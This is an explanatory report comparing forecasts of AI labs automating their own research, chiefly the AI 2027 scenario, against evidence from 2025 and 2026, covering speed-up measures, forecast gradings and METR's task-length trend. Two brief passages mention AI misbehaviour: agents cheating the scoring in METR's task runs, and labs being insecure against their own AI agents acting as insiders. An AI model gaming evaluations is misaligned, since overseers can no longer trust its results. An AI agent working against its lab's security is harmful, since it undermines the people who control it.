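# Forecasts of AI labs automating their own research, checked against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

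## What the scenarios claim and how a speed-up is measured

A lab-automation scenario describes, with dates, how an AI developer hands its coding, and then its research, to its own AI systems. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The scenarios of the 2020s add the year in which AI takes over the programming at a leading company, the number of months until it takes over the research, and the size of the speed-up at each step, so that anyone can later compare them with events.

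The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional company from unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 to automated research in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though it was not their median. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Company heads have made similar but briefer forecasts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) records that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called one "a few years away" in 2025.

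Two research groups come up often in this subject. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group wrote the AI 2027 scenario and keeps revising the model behind it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

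### The loop and its milestones

Research at an AI company runs in a cycle. Researchers think up ideas and rank them, write the code for an experiment, run it and read the results, which suggest further ideas. In the scenarios, AI takes over coding first. Experiments then start sooner, so the company tests more ideas per month. Some of those ideas go into the next model, which can take over more of the cycle, eventually including the choice of what to test. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue that coding comes first because developers can check code by running tests on it, while nobody has a quick test for whether a research idea is worth pursuing. The skill of choosing and interpreting experiments is called "research taste".

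Such a loop does not necessarily keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when it does. The analysis starts from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power ("compute") that a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. It considers the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with staff and compute held fixed. This percentage has two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which in most industries is well below 1% because ideas become harder to find. The second is indirect, as better algorithms make a better model, which then helps the search for further improvements. The size of this second part is the effect of better algorithms on the model multiplied by the effect of a better model on the search.

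If the parts add up to more than 1%, growth speeds up by itself. If they add up to less, the growth rate falls and the loop fades out, even when AI does most of the work. With made-up values of 0.4% for the direct effect and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% for the path through the models, the total is 0.8% and growth fades. Doubling the help that better models give would raise the total to 1.2%, and growth would speed up. The values can also fall over time, as human judgement, compute or data run short. Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good supposed.

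The AI Futures Project marks points along the loop with four milestones. The Superhuman Coder comes from *Takeoff Forecast*, and the exact tests for the other three come from the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | Meaning | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | An AI that does any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 agents per human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its top coder |
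| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the compute and with no human coders, the project moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | On 1% of the compute, the AI matches the research taste of a staff whose every member is as skilled as the best one; it must also qualify as an AC |
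| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |

AC is an easier target than SC because it does not require thirtyfold speed and numbers. The 2025 definition of SAR included the same thirtyfold requirement, but the current one does not. Part of any apparent shift in forecast dates can therefore come from the change of target. People at the company may still program after it reaches AC, since engineers working with AI may still outperform AI alone.

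### Four speed-ups

The claim that AI makes a lab "four times faster" can refer to any of four quantities. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it, where 1x means no effect. Labour uplift is the same factor for all of a research staff's work, including coding.

Suppose coding is 40% of the work and becomes 4x faster. A ten-week project used to contain four weeks of coding and six of other things. The coding now takes one week, the project takes seven, and the staff work 10/7, or about 1.4, times as fast. Writing s for the share of coding and g for coding uplift, the bottleneck formula is:

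labour uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Here that gives 1/(0.6 + 0.1). Infinitely fast coding would still yield only 1/0.6, about 1.7x, because the other six weeks remain.

The bottleneck formula assumes that AI helps only with code and that staff keep producing the same mix of code and other work. Both assumptions are doubtful. When code takes less time to write, people write more of it and run checks they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues did not all accept the modelling, gave a more general formula that adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how well code can stand in for other work. At σ = 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the result is the bottleneck formula's 1.4x. At σ = 1 labour uplift is g^s, in this case 4^0.4, or about 1.7x. At σ = 2 it is 2.2x. The same coding uplift can therefore raise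 the labour uplift for the whole staff to between 1.4x and 2.2x, before counting any help with non-coding work.

A lab could check one consequence of the fixed-proportions case. If coding were 40% of the work, code output could never grow by more than a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because the rest of the work would limit it. Engineers who produce many times more code than that are either not working in fixed proportions or writing a different kind of code.

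Reallocation also distorts estimates based on how long this week's work would have taken without AI. In the σ = 1 case, researchers still spend 40% of their time on code but work on it four times as fast, so the same work would have taken 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 weeks. Their real gain is only 1.7x, because they would never have written all that code by hand. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) separates these measures by asking how much faster every employee would have to do all their work, including meetings and thinking, for the company to accept that speed-up in exchange for giving up AI. That factor is labour uplift in the strict sense. Having X times as many employees is worth much less than having employees who are X times faster, and the fraction of code that AI writes is hard to convert into either.

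The software progress multiplier is how many times faster a lab improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's terms, the multiplier is 5 if one week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without, provided that the lab doesn't scale up its compute much in either case. (The AI Futures Project now calls the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".) It is normally lower than labour uplift because research also needs compute, and researchers who work faster still have to wait for the same chips. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. For the same reason, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a Superhuman Coder to speed up algorithmic progress only about 5x, although they took it to speed up coding about 100x.

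The conversion with the least settled evidence is from labour uplift to software progress, which depends on how much a shortage of chips holds research back. Redwood Research's rule of thumb multiplies labour uplift to the power 0.55 by the growth factor of experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, 4x labour becomes about 2.15x software progress. The post also treats labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would give 1.5x and 2.6x. Even that range may be too narrow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated from company data how well labour and compute replace each other, and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model they are strong substitutes. In the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) near 0, so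 faster labour achieves very little without more chips.

Overall AI progress also includes the gains from training on more compute. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of the speed-up in overall progress that comes from AI doing research work. If half of progress comes from algorithms and that half speeds up to 1.5x, overall progress runs at 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25x. The coding example added times because coding and other work take turns within a project, but here the rates add because better algorithms and bigger training runs contribute at the same time. If the compute half also sped up, to 1.2x, overall progress would run at 1.35x, but only 0.25 of the extra 0.35 would be due to AI.

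The half-and-half split between algorithms and compute is an assumption, which Forethought also makes when modelling a software intelligence explosion. Redwood Research credits algorithms with about two thirds, which turns the 1.25x into 1.33x. The two sources may not be separable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and if that still holds, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. All these conversions describe the rate at one moment and leave out the diminishing returns that set in as the easy ideas are used up.

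With fixed proportions, Redwood Research's exponent and an even split, the 4x coding speed-up in the example produces a 1.4x speed-up in labour, 1.2x in software progress and 1.1x in overall progress.

These distinctions matter because companies attach rules to the quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. It is met if capabilities progress runs, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. Kwa put the labour uplift needed for this doubling at about 3.5x, and Redwood Research put it at about 5.3x, using the same exponent. The figures differ because Kwa applied the doubling to research and development alone, while Redwood Research also counted the third of progress that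 comes from larger training runs and does not speed up.

### Kinds of evidence

No method measures any of the four directly at a lab. The cleanest method is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which tasks developers may do with AI and compare how long the tasks take. METR ran the best-known one in 2025. Such a trial measures coding uplift, and its main weakness is a selection effect, meaning that the people or tasks left in the study differ from those that dropped out. This problem gets worse as the tools improve because, as the AI Futures Project notes, people are less likely to join such a study if they think AI would be useful to them.

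Staff surveys are cheap and reach the people inside the labs, but respondents judge their own speed-up badly. METR (2026) reviewed one Anthropic risk report and found little evidential value in the report's staff survey, citing the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The wording of questions matters a great deal because "more productive" can mean many things. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, where value meant what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

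Task benchmarks give an AI a fixed set of problems and score the results. A common summary is the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The main weakness of benchmarks is how much they differ from real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that benchmark scores do not account for the ambiguous goals that lab researchers must manage or the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change helped. There is also no agreed time horizon at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder, which is a large part of why the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift. Long tasks are also expensive to build and to time with human experts, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports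 that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Output counts, such as lines of code or merged contributions per engineer, come from real work and don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they overstate the gain, because AI may write longer code for the same function, and engineers produce things they would not have bothered to make by hand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to correct for size by having language models estimate how long each contribution to an OpenAI coding project would take an experienced engineer without AI. It still treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

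Capability trends measure a research speed-up by its results, namely whether new models improve faster than before. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. A steeper trend is hard to attribute to AI doing research, because it may equally reflect more compute or a new training method. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the faster benchmark progress since 2024 came largely from companies scaling up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which they could not keep expanding at that pace. Separating the causes requires internal data. METR had access to such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on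 the ground that it could accelerate other developers.

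## The AI 2027 predictions for 2025 and 2026, graded

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues use a fictional company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever American developer is ahead. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain's models are called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. Most of the exact figures are in the notes to the story.

### The predictions, period by period

The mid-2025 chapter is titled "Stumbling Agents". In it, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet, but few people use them. Coding agents do better. They take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes to code on their own, "sometimes saving hours or even days". They are unreliable in practice, though impressive in chosen examples, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. In the notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted a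 score of 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert human gets about 70%. They predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs from open-source software projects.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is building the largest datacenters in the world in late 2025. They have the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and $100 billion has already been spent. The company's public model, Agent-0, took 10^27 operations to train, about fifty times as many as GPT-4, and the new datacenters will allow a training run of 10^28 operations. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research and finishes training Agent-1, which is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research", partly because the company prioritizes those skills and partly because its own codebase is good training material. Other developers are three to nine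 months behind.

The most important number for the lab is in the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", where OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally and makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. This software progress multiplier of 1.5x is a bolder claim than a 50% gain in coding speed. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 and no change in compute, it requires a labour uplift of about 2.1x across the whole research staff. If coding is 40% of the work and the proportions are fixed, as in the earlier example, even infinitely fast coding would raise the multiplier only to about 1.3x. To reach 1.5x, AI would have to help with more than code, or researchers would have to reorganise their work around code that is quick to produce.

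Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple long tasks, such as finishing a video game it has not played before. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". By the time OpenBrain releases Agent-1, several public models already match Agent-0, including one whose parameters anyone can download. In its notes, AI 2027 predicts scores of 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and 1.3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The RE-Bench score would match that of top experts given eight hours.

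In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", China's leadership begins to nationalise AI research. It pools the research in a collective led by DeepCent and sends more than 80% of new chips to one site beside a nuclear power plant. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence services plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. OpenBrain has by then protected itself from criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not from states.

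In the late 2026 section of AI 2027, titled "AI Takes Some Jobs", OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to adapt. The stock market has risen 30% over the year. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor could triple it. AI 2027 warns that its forecasts are substantially more uncertain beyond 2026.

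### An early outside check

The mid-2025 predictions could be checked within months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post from early October, estimated that reality was about one month behind the forecast. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September and scored 62% on OSWorld, against the predicted 65%, and 82% on SWE-bench Verified, against 85%. A few days later an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld.

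Commenters disputed both comparisons. The OSWorld scores came from a corrected edition of the benchmark, which raised one Claude model from 28% to 36% but lowered OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%. The 82% on SWE-bench came from a set-up in which the model makes several parallel attempts and an internal scoring model picks one. It is unclear whether the forecast meant scores of this kind, and the choice matters a good deal. The AI 2027 team later credited the best model of the period, Claude Opus 4.1, with 74.5%, while *Checking in on AI-2027* gave it 80%. One commenter calculated that even with parallel attempts allowed, the best score had risen 12 points in six months, where the scenario needed 15 in five. At that pace, progress forecast to take two years would take three.

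Some delay was likely because the authors built the story by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. A step can take much longer than its most likely duration, but it can't take less than zero time, so a chain of steps will usually end later than the most likely dates suggest. The authors' median date was also later than 2027, so a modest lag is only weak evidence against what they believed.

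Correct predictions about mid-2025 are weak evidence for the forecast too. AI 2027 made them in April 2025, and another commenter observed that even a sceptic would hardly have missed by more over so short a time. The contested part of AI 2027 is the sudden acceleration in 2027, and someone who thinks that part absurd could have written much the same chapter about 2025.

### The February 2026 grading

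In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts after the first year. They gave each measurable prediction a pace-of-progress score, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast as the scenario. The scores averaged about 0.65x. The data ran only to the end of 2025, so they excluded the coding models of early 2026, but the AI Futures Project doubted that including them would have changed the result much.

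The table lists several of the predictions alongside what happened. The OSWorld and Cybench results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares forecasts from a survey with the year's outcomes.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
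| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| OSWorld, early 2026 | 80% | 72.6% for 2025 |
| Cybench, early 2026 | 85% | 82% for 2025 |

The scenario clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Measured from the 72% that Lifland and Kokotajlo took as the starting point, it predicted a gain of 13 points by mid-2025, but the best model gained only 2.5. Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion, but reached that level four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was either on schedule or well behind, depending on which of two curves is used as the forecast.

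Growth in compute was mostly on pace, with one possible exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies say little about training compute. If the guess is right, the datacenters arrived roughly as predicted, but no company had yet done the giant training run they were meant for. That would also mean the models of 2025 improved for reasons other than those the scenario emphasised.

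The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and showed it booking a trip, much like the burrito order in the scenario. As predicted, such agents struggled to find users. Use of coding agents grew rapidly. By September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Coding agents were not used especially heavily through Slack or Teams. The authors thought coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they had expected.

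AI 2027 was less accurate about the leading lab. It described a company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the AI Futures Project put the real lead among American developers at zero to two months. AI helped a good deal with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. A reader also pointed out that the public seemed to get the best coding models only about a month after the companies did, while the scenario had suggested a longer period of private use. The AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this. The gap was slightly longer for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which the company used internally for six weeks before releasing it on 7 April.

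Dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by the pace score shows how long the milestone would take at that pace. The scenario reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 1.75 / 0.65, or about 2.7 years, which moves it to late 2027. Superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow down, and with that adjustment they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

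The division assumes that the delay stays proportional, and there is little reason to expect that. Compute and revenue can keep growing at two thirds of the forecast rate for years. But in the later part of the scenario, each model speeds up the making of the next, so a shortfall in that help would slow everything after it, while more help than expected would shrink the delay just as easily.

### Why the total depends on the averaging

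The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories and then across them. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. When they gave every prediction equal weight, the mean rose to 75% and the median to 84%.

Compute explains the difference, because it accounts for seven of the 15 individual predictions and was mostly on schedule. Suppose, with invented scores, that all seven compute predictions were at 1x, the other eight were at 0.5x, and the 15 fell into five categories, one of them compute. Counting each prediction once gives (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or 73%. Counting each category once gives (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%, from the same scores.

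The authors preferred the categories because their main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce. Chips are an input, while benchmarks and revenue are closer to what they want to forecast. That is a good reason not to let compute make up nearly half of the total, but it doesn't settle how to weight the other categories, and equal weights are also a judgement. A fair reading of the February result is that progress ran at between 58% and 84% of the predicted speed, which is a wide range for a forecast about the next two years. The division above puts coding automation in spring 2028 at the slower speed and spring 2027 at the faster one.

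### The research speed-up and Newman's objection

The software progress multiplier, or uplift, scored 0.17x, by far the worst of the scores that bear on lab automation. A few months after the grading, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued that this multiplier was the most important part of the forecast. In Newman's view, the 65% mainly reflected measures with no direct connection to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and datacenter construction. If the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, an average that treats that speed-up as one category among several will overstate how closely events are tracking the scenario.

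Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the 0.17x was misleading. They wrote AI 2027 before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, and they assumed a higher uplift for early 2025 than they later thought right. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for April. Kokotajlo said the slope was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line was lower. The score measures progress from the original assumption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.4x over the year, and it really rose from 1.0x to 1.2x. Uplift would have risen by the expected amount, but the score would be zero because it ended where the scenario started.

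The reply is right about the slope, and Newman added corrections to the essay, but much of the objection remains unanswered. If uplift at the end of 2025 was still at the level the authors had estimated for April, then by their own estimates the lab's research loop was running eight or nine months late. They acknowledged this in August, describing the low score as a real way in which events were behind schedule. Lifland also admitted that nobody can observe uplift directly and that the figure is an educated guess, which weakens both sides' arguments. The number that matters most to the scenario therefore had the least evidence behind it, and in February it relied heavily on one trial of early-2025 tools.

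The other dispute was about money. Newman had noted that revenue did better, at 80% of the prediction. Lifland explained that the 80% was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, and valuation, which they had scored at 44%. By the time of the exchange, revenue had moved further ahead and valuation was about on trend. Kokotajlo argued that revenue is closely tied to real-world capability, since customers pay for what works. Newman accepted that revenue was enormous for such a young technology, at around $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together, but thought it low given the benchmark scores. Both observations are consistent with a technology that is very useful in some jobs, above all programming, and hard to fit into many others. Neither observation measures how much faster the labs' own research was going.

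### The August 2026 regrade

Progress had earlier been slower than expected, but in April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. A July note on the February grading raised its total to about 75%. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same division as before gives coding automation in mid-2027.

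The two totals are not directly comparable. For the second grading, the AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. Dropping the SWE-bench miss raises the total, while dropping compute predictions that had been on schedule lowers it. The group also left out DeepCent's compute budget for lack of data and began estimating uplift separately for public models and for models inside the companies. Some of the rise from 65% must reflect real progress, since the spring evidence also points to it, but the totals can't show how much.

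AI 2027's largest error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in the public mind, as measured by a particular survey, and this helped hold down the August total. Its authors wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more than the impressions of people who spend their days among others interested in AI. One author agreed that the survey was better evidence for an outsider, but replied that public attention does not make AI advance faster or slower. Leaving the category out would have raised the measured pace of progress and brought the projected dates forward.

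The AI Futures Project called the early-2026 chapter "very on-point", citing its title, "Coding Automation". The title describes what happened to programming well, but the number inside the chapter is harder to defend. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI was giving AI researchers a labour uplift of 1.7x. With the 0.55 exponent, that gives a software progress multiplier of about 1.3x, some months after the scenario had OpenBrain at 1.5x. A higher exponent of 0.7 would give 1.45x, so the shortfall may be small. Evidence from spring 2026 confirmed that AI would take over much of the coding, but did not show that this was making research 50% faster.

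The authors counted the mid-2026 chapter as more of a miss. They are not specialists on China, but they thought they would have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring compute for them. But they still found 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute, and they considered the six-month lag about right. The version of the post on their blog puts the lag at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a copy on another site gives four. The authors distrusted the lower figure because it would have implied a Chinese model as capable as Mythos Preview.

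Security was weaker than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain had by this point protected itself against insiders and major criminal groups. The AI Futures Project thought that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve a rating for that level of security, because neither was secure against its own AI agents, a kind of insider that the rating scheme did not account for. It allowed that the companies might do better if only the protection of model weights were considered.

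### Late 2026

Both gradings stop before the scenario's last chapter of 2026, so the comparison below is independent of the authors' scores. Some of the chapter's predictions about the lab can already be checked. The first difficulty with its predictions about the cheaper model and jobs is that they are poor tests.

The tenfold price cut predicted for Agent-1-mini in autumn 2026 would continue a trend that was already visible in April 2025. AI 2027 itself cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fiftyfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes seven months, roughly the time between the releases of Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini. The prediction also leaves out how capable the mini model is, so there is no way to tell which product should count.

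The statement that AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones" is close to unfalsifiable. The prediction about junior software engineers is better because it names a group and a direction, but it doesn't quantify "turmoil". Fewer openings for beginners would fit it, but so would a slump in technology hiring that had causes other than AI. A proper test would need an estimate of how many juniors companies would have hired without AI. The 30% rise in the stock market and the protest of 10,000 people are much easier to check once the year is over, though neither is strong evidence about automated research. The revenue and valuation figures are more useful. For a leading company at the end of 2026, AI 2027 gives $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

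In the scenario, AI doubles the lab's pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. If algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress, AI speeds up overall progress by 1.5x. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues derived a figure of 1.7x for Anthropic from METR's outside assessment and placed it five months ahead of AI 2027. The measure that had scored worst in February was therefore ahead of schedule, at least at one company. But METR, which put Anthropic's total speed-up at about 2x, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24x, and Anthropic would still be behind the scenario.

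## The task-length curve behind AI 2027

In the February grading, the score for METR's time horizon depended on which of two curves counted as the forecast. The AI 2027 team had extrapolated the same measure to predict when the Superhuman Coder would arrive, so the difference between the curves affects the scenario's central forecast.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which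 it cheated the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals H, the success rate is one half.

For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a b of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Because the curve is shallow, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by more than four fifths.

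Success rates on individual tasks vary a good deal around the average. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

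### From the trend to a Superhuman Coder

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who made the timelines forecast for AI 2027, used the 80% horizon. They started from 15 minutes, with a central doubling time of 4.5 months, and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a Superhuman Coder. Jurkovic's central estimate of the required length was 1.5 months. Lifland's was ten years, because he allowed more for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work. They then added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up research in the meantime.

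Counting 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, 1.5 months is about 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months takes ten doublings. Ten years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, which takes 16.3 doublings. The table shows when an AI would reach each length, starting from April 2025 and leaving out the extra months and the research speed-up.

| First doubling takes | 1.5 months, steady doubling | 10 years, steady doubling | 1.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 10 years, each doubling 10% shorter |
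|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Early 2031 | Late 2034 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 5.5 months | Late 2029 | Autumn 2032 | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2030 | Summer 2027 | End of 2027 |

If the doubling time stays constant, the dates run from 2028 to 2034. The date is 2027 only if the doubling time starts at the shortest value considered and then shrinks. A shrinking doubling time also makes the required task length matter much less. With an initial doubling time of four months, raising the required length from 1.5 months to ten years delays the date by 25 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only seven months if it shrinks.

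Lifland and Jurkovic gave the steady and the shrinking versions about 40% weight each. Their main argument for shrinkage was that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. A week-long project requires many skills that an hour-long task does not, but a year-long project may not require many more. They guessed that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. They also cited METR's data for 2024 and 2025, in which the horizon doubled every 3.5 months. Finally, they argued that an AI able to do everything people can should have no limit on task length, though they were unsure whether METR's definition allowed an infinite horizon.

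Lifland and Jurkovic added the effect of AI's help with research to every run, separately from these reasons, so even the runs they called "exponential" grew faster than exponentially.

### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model and its code. The best-known objection is that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total is 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite regardless of where it started. With the model's central values, an AI that begins at 15 minutes reaches the 1.5-month requirement in 29 months, and one that begins at 15 nanoseconds reaches it in just under 45. When a Reddit user ran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the forecast still peaked in mid-2026, although its median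 moved out to 2035.

titotal allowed that a model can still be sound if it reaches infinity only beyond the range of interest. But this particular curve still needs justification, and METR's 11 data points could not provide it. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, and they fitted almost equally well, though one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits (a hyperbola also reaches infinity at a fixed date) and found that the exponential fitted much better.

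The formula for the research speed-up was also faulty. Lifland and Jurkovic set the speed-up at about 1.1x for the start of the simulation, but when titotal ran the formula back to 2022, it gave about 0.6x instead of something close to 1x. The model therefore implied that AI had already sped up research by far more than the 3–30% Jurkovic had estimated.

The forecasters preferred a second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the write-up was misleading.

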